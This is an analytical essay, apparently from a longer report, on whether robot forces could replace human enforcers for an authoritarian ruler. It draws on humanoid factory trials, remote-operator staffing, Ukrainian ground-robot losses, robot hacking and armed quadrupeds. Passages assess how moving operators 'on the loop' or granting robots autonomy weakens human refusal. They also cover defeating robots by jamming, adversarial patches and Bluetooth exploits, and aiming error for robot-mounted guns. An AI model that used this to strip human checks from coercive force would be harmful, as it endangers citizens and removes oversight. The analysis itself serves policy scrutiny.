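One of the best-documented deployments is at the BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month project there in which the company's previous model, Figure 02, loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The robot ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. Its forearm failed more than any other component because it packed three movable joints, wiring and electronics into a small, hot space. For Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist.

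The company set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions in a shift. It reports "minimal hardware failures" but gives no count, and Assembly Magazine notes that it shared no data on how well the robots met the targets. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates that the robot loaded just under 72 parts an hour. Three parts every 84 seconds would have been 129 an hour. Waiting for the line may account for much of the difference, so this doesn't prove that the robot was too slow. BMW was satisfied enough to continue and plans to use Figure 03 to put parts in order for assembly.

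The job tested the robot's arms far more than its legs. Figure estimates that the robot took at least 1.2 million steps, or roughly 1,000 an hour. A patrol robot that took two steps a second would reach that total in 167 hours, about three weeks of daily eight-hour shifts.

Figure's longest continuous run came in May 2026, when three Figure 03 robots took turns at a conveyor belt for 200 hours. They turned 249,560 packages barcode-side down, at about 2.9 seconds each. Figure's chief executive said there were no failures, although heise online mentions dropped and misplaced packages. In Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard called the run impressive but said the machines still looked more like a "science project" than a system ready for real logistics. The run is better evidence of endurance than anything from the BMW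 plant because the public could watch it. Even so, a robot that averaged only 67 hours between failures would have about a 5% chance of running for 200 hours without one.

The longest operating record Agility can cite is over 65,000 hours, across all its robots. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, so that total would cover about seven posts for a year. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* describes its Digit robots carrying plastic storage boxes for the logistics company GXO in Georgia. A person moving one box every 20 seconds, 40 hours a week, would take about 14 weeks to move 100,000. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market reports, also lists eight-hour daily shifts at a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina since early 2025.

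Agility hasn't sold many robots. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports nine customer sites and $1.8 million in net sales. The company has over $300 million in orders for Digit 5. But according to DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu*, these orders depend on the robot's speed, its uninterrupted running time and how accurately it places things, so the buyers evidently don't regard those qualities as settled.

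### Output compared with a person

Robots have nearly matched people at one narrow task, handling packages. In a ten-hour contest before the 200-hour run, a Figure 03 handled 12,732 packages and an intern handled 12,924. The gap is large in other work. UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said the Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026). A person also had to change the robot's hands between tasks. UBTech hopes to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027.

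City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing factory where 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics each take 35–40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. In a year, the robots ran for around 1,000 hours and completed over 60,000 parts. The 1,000 hours are presumably a total for all 15 robots, or about 67 hours each, since the output would otherwise be only four parts per robot per hour.

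In a factory, a slow robot can make up for its speed by working longer. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a measure of this proposed by the Chinese maker AGIBOT, which multiplies the number of robots by their autonomous working hours and their output relative to a benchmark. A robot that works 20 hours a day at 40% of a person's speed scores 8, the same as a person on an eight-hour shift. This mostly doesn't work in enforcement, where a robot too slow to stop someone can't make up for it by working more hours.

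### Why 99% is not enough

Small failure rates add up to far more over a whole shift than over the few steps of an arrest. At BMW's required pace, a ten-hour shift has about 428 loading cycles. A robot with a 99% success rate would on average get four of them wrong, and its chance of a perfect shift would be

0.99⁴²⁸ ≈ 1.4%.

Figure's robot can meet its targets of 99% accuracy and no interventions only if it can correct nearly all its own mistakes or the production line can tolerate them. The Kuavo robots succeeded with over 98% of their parts, but that rate still allows for more than 1,000 failures in a year, or about one per hour of running.

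A checkpoint robot that takes papers from 500 people in a shift must fail no more than about once in 10,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finishing the shift without a failure. With each failure, a person may be hurt, walk through unchecked, or hold up the queue until somebody comes to help.

Robots in less orderly places also meet situations they have never practised. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, relays a newsletter's account of six AGIBOT humanoids that worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. They handled 1,730 tasks in total. Four finished the shift, one couldn't manage the shelf-stocking, and one walked out of the shop after failing to get around a full rubbish bin.

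## Remote operators and the people a robot force still needs

When a robot meets a situation it can't handle, a person has to step in, often from a distant control room. A ruler with a robot police force would therefore still depend on operators. How many he needs depends mainly on how long each robot can work without help, and that time is likely to be shortest during unrest, when he needs the robots most.

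### From remote control to autonomy

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) lists four ways to divide control between a person and a robot. The table adds full autonomy and shows what a typical robot would do if its operator stopped cooperating.

| Type of control | What the person does | What the robot does | If the person stops cooperating |
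|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Directs every movement | Follows the commands | It stops |
| Shared control | Steers continuously | Corrects the commands, for example to avoid a wall | It stops |
| Traded control | Gives it an errand, such as going to a doorway, and takes over when necessary | Completes the errand alone | It finishes the errand and waits |
| Supervisory control | Sets goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong | Plans and acts by itself most of the time | It carries on until it needs help |
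| Full autonomy | Switches it on | Everything else | It carries on |

Armed forces classify weapons by who chooses the target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets itself, but an operator can watch and halt the attack. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement once activated. A robot could walk across a square by itself and still need a person to approve each shot. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people.

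An operator in the loop, whose approval the robot needs before it acts, can refuse by doing nothing, perhaps claiming that the picture froze. When the operator is on the loop, the robot acts unless stopped, so refusing means pressing a stop button, an open act of disobedience that a commander can record and punish. Moving operators from the first role to the second makes refusal harder even if the control room employs just as many people.

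### Delay, lost video and a narrow view

A remote operator sees the scene slightly late, and each command takes more time to reach the robot. The median delay each way between a Waymo robotaxi and its American assistants is about 150 milliseconds, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). With that delay, a wrist pulled away at 2 m/s would move 60 cm between the camera capturing it and the robot receiving the command to grab it, even if the operator reacted instantly.

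MacKenzie and Ware measured how delay affects a much easier task in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993). Volunteers used a mouse to move a cursor to a stationary target. With a delay of 225 milliseconds, they took 64% longer than with almost no delay and made about three times as many errors.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) lists the delays that American self-driving companies disclosed. The averages ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds each way, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Most of the companies' operators only advise the car, which drives itself. Tesla lets its operators drive remotely, but at no more than 10 miles per hour.

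Weak connections also lower the video frame rate. *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) found that many tasks need about 15 frames a second. If the connection fails completely, a robotaxi can usually pull over and wait. A robot holding a prisoner's wrist has no equally safe option, because letting go frees the prisoner and holding on may injure her.

Even with a good video feed, the operator has a narrow view and can't feel the ground or hear clearly where a shout came from. In *"Where Am I?"* (2004), Yanco and Drury reported that people driving search robots spent about 30% of their time just working out where the robot was and what was around it.

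Shared control can reduce these problems. The robot can adjust its balance and grip many times a second, while the operator decides whom to hold and when to let go. Distance alone adds little delay, since light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. A ruler could therefore put the operators in a different province from the people they police.

### How many robots one person can run

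Engineers call the number of robots that one operator can supervise at once the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed an early equation for it, and Crandall and colleagues give this version:

fan-out = time a robot can work alone / time it needs attention + 1

The added 1 is the robot that the operator is currently helping. If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one operator can run

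10 / 2 + 1 = 6 robots.

A hundred robots on duty would need 17 operators at a time. To staff a 168-hour week with people who work 40 hours each, the force would need

17 × 168 / 40 ≈ 71 operators.

Staffing the same hundred posts with human guards would take 420 people. If each robot fails once in 100 hours of operation, a hundred robots running around the clock will fail 168 times a week. At five hours of work per repair, the robots would also need 21 technicians.

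The formula gives an upper limit on fan-out for identical robots whose tasks don't depend on one another. Operators also need time to catch up whenever they switch robots. If this adds a minute to the two minutes of attention in the example, the fan-out drops from 6 to about 4.3. Crandall and colleagues explain that clutter shortens the time a robot can work alone. That time ends when performance becomes unacceptable, so a regime that tolerates more mistakes can leave its robots alone for longer and employ fewer operators.

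*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can actually work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. An operator who doesn't trust a robot will check on it early and have less time for the others. In the study, the two most common fan-out formulas overestimated how many robots people could manage.

### Supervision in practice

The best public figure for how many robots a remote operator can support comes from robotaxis. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each assistant covered fewer active cars than that, since not every car is on the road at once. At one operator per 43 robots, a hundred robots would need only three operators at a time, or about 13 employees across all shifts.

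All seven companies in Markey's investigation refused to disclose how often their operators intervene, but Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so assistants can spend at most about 106 seconds on the average ride.

Waymo's assistants answer questions from cars that drive themselves on mapped roads, where other people mostly want to avoid a collision. An enforcer robot could rely much less on maps and on other people's cooperation. Comparable figures for delivery robots seem to be scarce. Nuro, which began with delivery vehicles, was one of the companies that refused to disclose their intervention rates.

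Military ground robots vary widely in how many operators they need. A fully teleoperated robot needs at least one operator the whole time, and so would Fuxi, a Chinese military humanoid, whenever someone ran it through its maker's teleoperation system. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, by Adams, Hamell and Walker, describes a US military exercise in which one person supervised more than 100 small drones and ground vehicles in a training town. The supervisor's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time. The swarm scouted buildings, which is a much simpler task for each machine than making an arrest.

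### When many robots need help at once

Even on a quiet day, the number of robots that need help at once varies. If each of the hundred robots in the example independently needs attention one sixth of the time, 17 operators would be too few about 40% of the time. With 25 operators on duty, there would be too few only about 1% of the time.

Adding a few spare operators works only if the robots run into trouble independently, but a protest or riot causes trouble for many robots at once. Suppose 60 of the hundred face angry crowds, and each can work alone for one minute before it needs four minutes of an operator's attention. Their fan-out is 1 / 4 + 1 = 1.25, so they need 48 operators. The other 40 robots need 7, for a total of 55, more than three times the usual number.

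Waymo had a mild version of this problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Its cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent a request for a remote worker to confirm. Waymo said a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and the slow replies contributed to congestion. Nobody was attacking the cars or jamming their radio links, as protesters might do to police robots.

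A force with 71 operators could call in everyone for a day or two, but it would need about 231 to keep 55 on duty around the clock for weeks. The alternative is to let the robots do more without an operator's approval. Unrest therefore gives a ruler a strong reason to remove people from decisions just when the robots are most likely to make serious mistakes.

### The people who can still refuse

Teleoperation moves the person who can refuse an order from the street to a control room, and probably makes refusal less likely. An operator is in no physical danger, may never have visited the city, and sees a woman sitting in the road only on a screen. If one operator won't continue, a supervisor can transfer the robot to another within seconds.

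Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), offer some evidence on how distance from a victim affects obedience. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly painful electric shocks, which were fake. When the victim was in another room, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. When they had to press the victim's hand onto a shock plate, 12 of 40 did. The groups were small, and critics doubt that all the volunteers believed the shocks were real.

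Some people who work remotely still act on conscience. Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst who had helped the US military find targets for drone strikes, leaked documents about the programme and was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021. His leak did not stop the strikes. But dissenters in a control room have access to good evidence, because they can see and perhaps copy the video from every robot they run.

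A ruler might need only a small group of operators, whom he could choose carefully. At Waymo's ratio, about 230 operators could replace 10,000 enforcers if each robot could do one enforcer's work, and he could know all 230 by name. Waymo already screens its remote assistants with criminal background checks, drug tests and driving-history reviews. Half of them work overseas, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, so a ruler could presumably hire foreigners with no ties to the people they control. He would then depend on the foreign country not to cut the connection.

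This reply is persuasive for routine guarding and for a short coup, because a loyal group could work overtime for a few days. It is weaker for a long occupation with repeated unrest, because the ruler would need a larger reserve of screened operators, as well as trusted mechanics and network engineers. If five of the 17 operators on duty walked out together, 30 robots would be unsupervised until replacements arrived.

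### Rules on human judgment over force

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control each attack, and that what is "appropriate" varies with the situation. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. The department must notify Congress of any waiver.

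The directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, but it applies only to the Department of Defense, so it doesn't bind a city police force. It also excludes unarmed platforms, which could arguably include a humanoid that restrains people with its hands. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a bill that would write the human-judgment rule into law. The bill would require a way to stop each system, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of how it selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

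China's declared position sounds stricter. Its defence ministry says weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference, said humans must keep the final decision over weapons. He supported a binding international agreement "when conditions are mature", according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. These statements do not specify how much control a person must have. Reuters describes a 2025 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that discussed authorising robots to fire on a living target after a human had verified it.

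In a working paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed to target people, including those triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. This would rule out autonomous armed guards, but the proposal isn't law. In November 2026, governments gave themselves two more years to develop an agreement but did not commit to making it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, and that the talks require consensus.

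Even a binding agreement might not cover a ruler's use of robots against his own citizens. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governs armed conflict and excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. Human rights law and national law would still apply, but a ruler who controls the courts can ignore both. He can also rewrite his own defence ministry's directives. Rules made beforehand could still slow him down if they require stop buttons, manual controls and target records, which give operators a way to refuse and investigators some evidence.

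All of these rules would allow a loyal human to approve every shot, so they protect people more from a machine's mistakes than from an operator who does whatever the ruler wants. Davidson and colleagues address the political danger more directly by recommending that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

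## Working where people resist

Even with a willing operator, a robot is no use to a ruler if opponents disable it or block its commands. They can jam its radio, cover its cameras, break into its software or knock it over. The best evidence on how robots cope comes from Ukraine, where both armies use large numbers of wheeled and tracked UGVs and try hard to destroy each other's. Most of these machines carry cargo over open ground, so only part of the evidence applies to policing.

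### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukrainian UGVs completed a record 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, more than four times the January figure, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The table's mission counts come from Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), and its counts of Russian robots come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026).

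| Month in 2026 | Missions by Ukrainian UGVs | Russian UGVs that Ukraine says it struck |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,664 | 370 |
| July | 19,940 | 456 |
| August | 25,143 | 511 |

Both columns come from one side in a war. Ukrainian units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to log every trip. The mission counts also leave out robots that never arrived. The figures for Russian losses are even less certain. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally was only 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. One possible reason for the gap is that a robot can be hit, repaired and hit again.

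Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade says that only 2% of its ground-robot tasks are combat and about 95% are logistics and evacuation (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*).

Nobody seems to publish a loss rate for the whole fleet, but some units have given figures. A commander quoted by Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*, said that robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four. If the risk is the same on every trip, an average life of 3.5 missions means a loss rate of

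1 / 3.5 ≈ 29% per mission,

compared with about 7% before. A robot's chance of surviving ten trips would have dropped from 46% to about 3%. At that rate, October's missions would have cost Ukraine about 9,000 robots. Its defence ministry had contracted for just over 22,000 in the first eight months of the year, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), so losses near Kupiansk are probably well above the average. In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, an officer says that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five.

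Russian drones destroy most Ukrainian UGVs, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Mines, gunfire, lost signals and rough ground account for others, and some robots break down on their first mission. Predictable routes add to the losses, and Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* describes operators who sent supplies along the same route for half a year. A guard robot on a fixed patrol would be just as easy to ambush.

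### When the link fails

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calls communication the most important and difficult problem for ground robots. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, he explains that a robot without its control channel either stops or goes out of control. Bidochko and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describe drawbacks to each of the main ways of keeping a robot under control.

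| Method | What defeats it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Jamming, hills and buildings | Short range; many early robots reached only 2–5 km |
| Relay through an aircraft or another robot | Jamming, or loss of the relay | Extra machines and crew |
| Satellite | Jamming of the satellite frequencies | Often too little capacity for continuous video |
| Fibre-optic cable | Blasts, shrapnel and rough ground, but not jamming | Ties the robot to a limited distance |
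| Autonomy | Obstacles and situations the software can't handle | More computing on board and fewer human decisions |

An unreliable connection to the operator can be nearly as bad as none. Isegoria's blog post *If they ran 100 missions like that, 95 would fail* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian operator who guided a robot carrying a casualty across 1.7 km of hostile ground. The satellite connection dropped every five metres, or about 340 times, and the trip took two and a half hours.

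Satellite positioning often fails too. Russian jamming forces the same operator's unit to steer by landmarks, using video from a drone overhead. A false positioning signal could be worse than none, because the robot may drive to the wrong place without detecting the error. A robot can guard against both jamming and false signals by comparing its surroundings with a stored map, which somebody has to make beforehand and keep up to date. Police robots would need such maps anyway, since satellite positioning works badly indoors.

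Buildings are a serious problem for radio even when nobody is jamming it. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute's article, drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. His team's missions failed most often because the robot lost its signal around buildings and ditches. When that happened, the team leader had to disarm the bomb by hand. If a police robot lost contact on a staircase, an officer might likewise have to go in after it.

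A government has some advantages over an army in keeping its robots connected. It can put transmitters in stations and main squares, and its robots can use the mobile phone network, which reaches most stairwells. But governments often shut down mobile internet during protests, which would cut off the robots too unless they had reserved access.

Ukraine is trying to use autonomy to make its robots less dependent on the link to their operators. *В Хартии впервые испытали НРК с искусственным интеллектом* (NV, 2026) reports that a supply robot drove 93% of a 20 km route by itself in October, after another robot had scanned the route with lidar. An operator drove the remaining 1.4 km. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes by flying drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such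 systems are still rare. Bidochko cites a robot maker's estimate that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

Jamming, like unrest, therefore gives a ruler an incentive to let robots act without an operator. A robot that stops when it loses contact is fairly safe but easy to defeat. One that carries on is harder to defeat, but nobody can order it to stop, even if its operator has second thoughts.

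### Blocked and misled sensors

Blinding a robot takes no technical skill. In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco used a security robot to patrol the pavements around its building. Somebody threw a tarpaulin over it, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. In 2023 activists in the same city put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis to immobilise them, and the cars stopped, as their designers intended.

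Misleading a robot takes more work. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a printed picture that could hide the person holding it from a widely used detector. They optimised the picture against that detector, so it might not work on another, and it wouldn't hide the person's shape from lidar.

The usual defence is to combine several kinds of sensor and place them far enough apart that one splash can't cover them all. Cameras on buildings and drones can also help a blinded robot, as long as its link still works. Extra sensors add cost, weight and power use, and a thick enough coat of paint blocks both cameras and lidar. Designers also have to decide what the robot should do once it can't see, because it may trample somebody if it keeps moving in a crowd.

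### Compromised software

Attackers who get into a robot's software may be able to spy through it, disable it or give it orders. In 2025 researchers disclosed several flaws in robots from Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1 humanoid. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes one in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robot. It could let somebody nearby run their own commands on three humanoid models and two quadrupeds. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who published the flaw that September, warned that an infected robot could automatically infect others within Bluetooth range.

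Two other disclosures concerned surveillance. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that the G1 sent data about its condition and sensors to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. A survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), reports that the G1 also captured audio and that a flaw in the older Go1 quadruped allowed remote surveillance without a password or other check.

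Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained a key to an outside cloud service used by the Go1, that it had shut the service down, and that later models were not affected. After the Bluetooth flaw became public, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Such fixes protect only the robots whose owners install them. Makris and Finisterre said they had first contacted Unitree in May and that it had stopped answering in July.

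Security varies a lot between makers. The survey describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted benchmark. But robots sold to militaries aren't always secure. In October 2025, Spain's cybersecurity agency disclosed serious flaws in the Vision 60, a quadruped that American and allied forces use for guarding and reconnaissance.

Shared software makes these flaws much more dangerous for a robot police force than for a single owner. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 robots, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the risks are independent, he should expect to lose about 100 robots, and the chance of losing even 200 is negligible. If all the robots share one flaw, the expected loss is still 100, but he now has a 1% chance of losing all 10,000 at once. An attacker might also turn them against him, far faster than anyone could bribe 10,000 police officers.

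A fleet can fail this way without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Engineers can limit such damage by releasing updates to a few machines first, though this delays urgent fixes. They can also make each robot check that an update came from its maker, but this doesn't help if the maker is disloyal or an attacker has stolen its signing key. A ruler who buys robots abroad also has to trust the foreign company, and probably its government.

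Using many different designs offers some protection because one flaw is unlikely to affect them all, although different models may still share a component. Ukraine has this variety by accident. According to The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026), about 270 manufacturers there make some 550 models of UGV. But their motors, power connectors and even nuts and bolts differ, so mechanics can't easily move parts from one model to another. Ukraine's army regards the variety as a problem and wants to standardise.

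### Pushed over, trapped or captured

Good balance can't make a light robot immovable. The ground can resist a sideways push only up to the friction under the robot's feet. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the limit for an 80 kg humanoid is

0.6 × 80 × 9.81 ≈ 471 newtons,

however cleverly it steps. Two people of the same weight with equally good shoes can push twice as hard. The same limit applies to police officers, who deal with it by forming lines or bringing vehicles. A one-tonne robot vehicle with its brakes on could resist about a dozen people, but it couldn't follow them upstairs.

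Trapping a robot may need even less force. The account on Isegoria's blog describes stray electric cables and village power lines tangling in the tracks of a Ukrainian unit's robots. The unit built a special robot to pull out stranded ones. This works on an empty road at night, but recovery would be much harder in a crowd that wanted to keep the robot. Guards over the wheels or legs reduce the risk of tangling but add weight and collect mud.

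Armour has similar drawbacks. Bidochko notes that it makes robots heavier, hotter and more expensive, so Ukraine has mostly chosen light ones that it can replace quickly. Damaged robots can also be repaired. Fanatik's *Războiul din Ucraina, într-o nouă fază SF, după folosirea dronelor* relays a claim from soldiers of the Khartia unit that about 90% of a robot's parts survive a hit, and that some robots return to work the same day. Such quick repairs depend on mechanics close to the front, and Rivero describes workshops of ten to twelve people inside each brigade's drone battalion.

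A captured robot can also expose secrets. Militarnyi warns that humanoids store and transmit a great deal of sensitive information. In a police robot, this might include patrol routes and pictures of informers. Encrypting the stored data helps and has few drawbacks. A charge that destroys a captured robot would protect more, but a police force could hardly set one off among bystanders. If the robot is armed, its captors may also get a gun.

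### Taking a position and searching a flat

Robots in Ukraine have done some of what enforcers do. In summer 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and drones whose operator was miles away. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports the unit commander's claim, which is hard to confirm, that this was the first time robots had taken a position and prisoners without infantry. A single ground robot with a machine gun reportedly held another position for 45 days. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) adds that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so its crew must have serviced it about 22 times.

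The best-documented attack targeted ten Russian soldiers in a building in Kupiansk in February 2026. One ground robot fired rockets at the building, and two others carried explosive charges of 200 and 250 kg. The robots' commander, Andrii Kopach, said in 24 Kanal's *Когда роботы с ИИ смогут сами уничтожать оккупантов* that the operators were more than 40 km away, although a mobile team went closer. Ukrainian infantry then entered the area on foot. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* mentions dozens of planners, scouts, mechanics and other staff behind the operation. In 24 Kanal's *От первой роботизированной миссии и до сих пор*, Kopach credited planning, weather and luck, and said such attacks had become technically easier since 2024 but tactically much harder.

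These cases suggest that an armed machine can make people surrender by threatening them, but they are poor evidence that a robot could search an apartment block. The Kupiansk robots blew up part of a defended building, which few police forces could do to arrest one tenant. The prisoners followed instructions, so no robot had to hold anyone. In Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, soldiers who use UGVs every day said the machines can't clear a building or a trench as infantry can. Legged robots might manage stairs better, but they would have the same trouble with radio signals and locked doors.

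Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, as tanks do without infantry. An occupier has to hold territory every day, in thousands of places.

### An army and a crowd

An unarmed crowd has no explosive drones or mines and usually no powerful jammers, so a police robot would avoid the main causes of robot losses in Ukraine. It would also work close to its workshop, on paved streets, under a government that controls the radio spectrum.

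But a crowd is usually much closer to the robot than an army is. Ukrainian robots survive partly by staying out of sight, and they attack from a distance or destroy themselves in the process. A robot making an arrest has to come within arm's length of people who can cover its cameras, throw a net over it or sit on it, and it may face hundreds of them at once. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company suspended its service downtown. The cars were not there to control anyone and did not defend themselves.

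A robot could defend itself with tear gas, electric shocks or bullets. These weapons would keep many people away, but using them would mean injuring people to protect a machine. Most protesters would hesitate to kill a police officer, but far fewer would hesitate to wreck a robot, so robots might be attacked more often than officers are. A ruler who wanted to look legitimate would then have to let the crowd destroy some of them.

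Ukrainian loss rates can't predict how long police robots would last. Losses could be far lower at a quiet checkpoint, and higher when a robot tries to drag somebody out of an angry crowd.

### Replacing lost robots

A ruler might not care how many robots he loses. In the Reuters report, a deputy commander calls a UGV "a hunk of iron" that does the job soldiers used to do. Robots don't panic when the machine beside them burns, they don't desert, and losing them doesn't lead to funerals that turn other soldiers against the war. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, whose rescue took more attempts than any commander could have made with stretcher teams. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed before a seventh brought him back alive.

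Robots are also cheap by military standards. Fanatik puts the cost of a ground robot that soldiers build themselves at about $5,500, and CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* puts a factory model at about $30,000, or $50,000 with a machine gun. Suppose a police force has 1,000 robots at $30,000 each, loses 100 a day, and can repair two thirds of those. Replacing the other 33 would cost about $1 million a day. It would cost about $5 million with humanoids at $150,000 each, the price of the Phantom that its maker tried out in Ukraine. Most governments could pay either amount for several weeks.

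Time limits a plotter more than money does. If he loses half his robots on the first night of a coup, he can't wait for a factory to build more. Over a longer period, he needs stocks of robots and spare parts, and mechanics who keep coming to work. Robots that share software or a radio network can also all stop at once, as in a mass desertion, though engineers may be able to restart them.

Expendable robots still need human operators. According to Bidochko, each additional drone generally requires another operator, and The Strategist reports that training people to operate ground robots can take months. A force that loses many robots keeps its experienced operators, which is an advantage over infantry as long as there are enough new robots for them to run. Vivdych reports Ukraine's claim that losses of ground robots have forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs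 again. A regime that ran short of robots during an uprising would have to send police officers instead, and they could refuse.

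## Armed quadrupeds and humanoids in military trials

The ground robots used in combat in Ukraine run on wheels or tracks. Armies have also put guns on legged robots, which could in principle follow people up stairs and into their flats. Trials since 2023 show that a quadruped can carry and fire a rifle, but no army seems to have published hit rates. Military humanoids are much less advanced, and some still collapse during demonstrations.

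### Aiming from a moving body

The simplest way to arm a quadruped is to bolt a rifle along its back. The robot has to aim with its whole body, turning on its feet and bending its legs to tilt the barrel. Better systems use a small turret, with one motor to swing the gun from side to side and another to tilt it. A camera next to the barrel shows the target, and software corrects the aim for the distance to the target, the drop of the bullet, and the gap between camera and barrel.

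Tiny errors of angle matter. At 100 metres, a gun that points one degree off misses by

100 × tan 1° ≈ 1.75 metres.

To hit a torso 40 cm wide at 100 metres, a robot has to point its gun within about 0.11 degrees of the centre. A walking robot's body tilts by far more than that at every step. A stabilised turret measures the movement with a gyroscope and turns the gun the opposite way, but always slightly late. If the body is rocking at 20 degrees a second and the correction lags by 10 milliseconds, the gun is 0.2 degrees off. The shot then lands 35 cm from the centre at 100 metres, but only 7 cm from it at 20 metres. A robot should therefore stop walking before it takes a long shot, but it could probably hit someone in a corridor or at a checkpoint without stopping.

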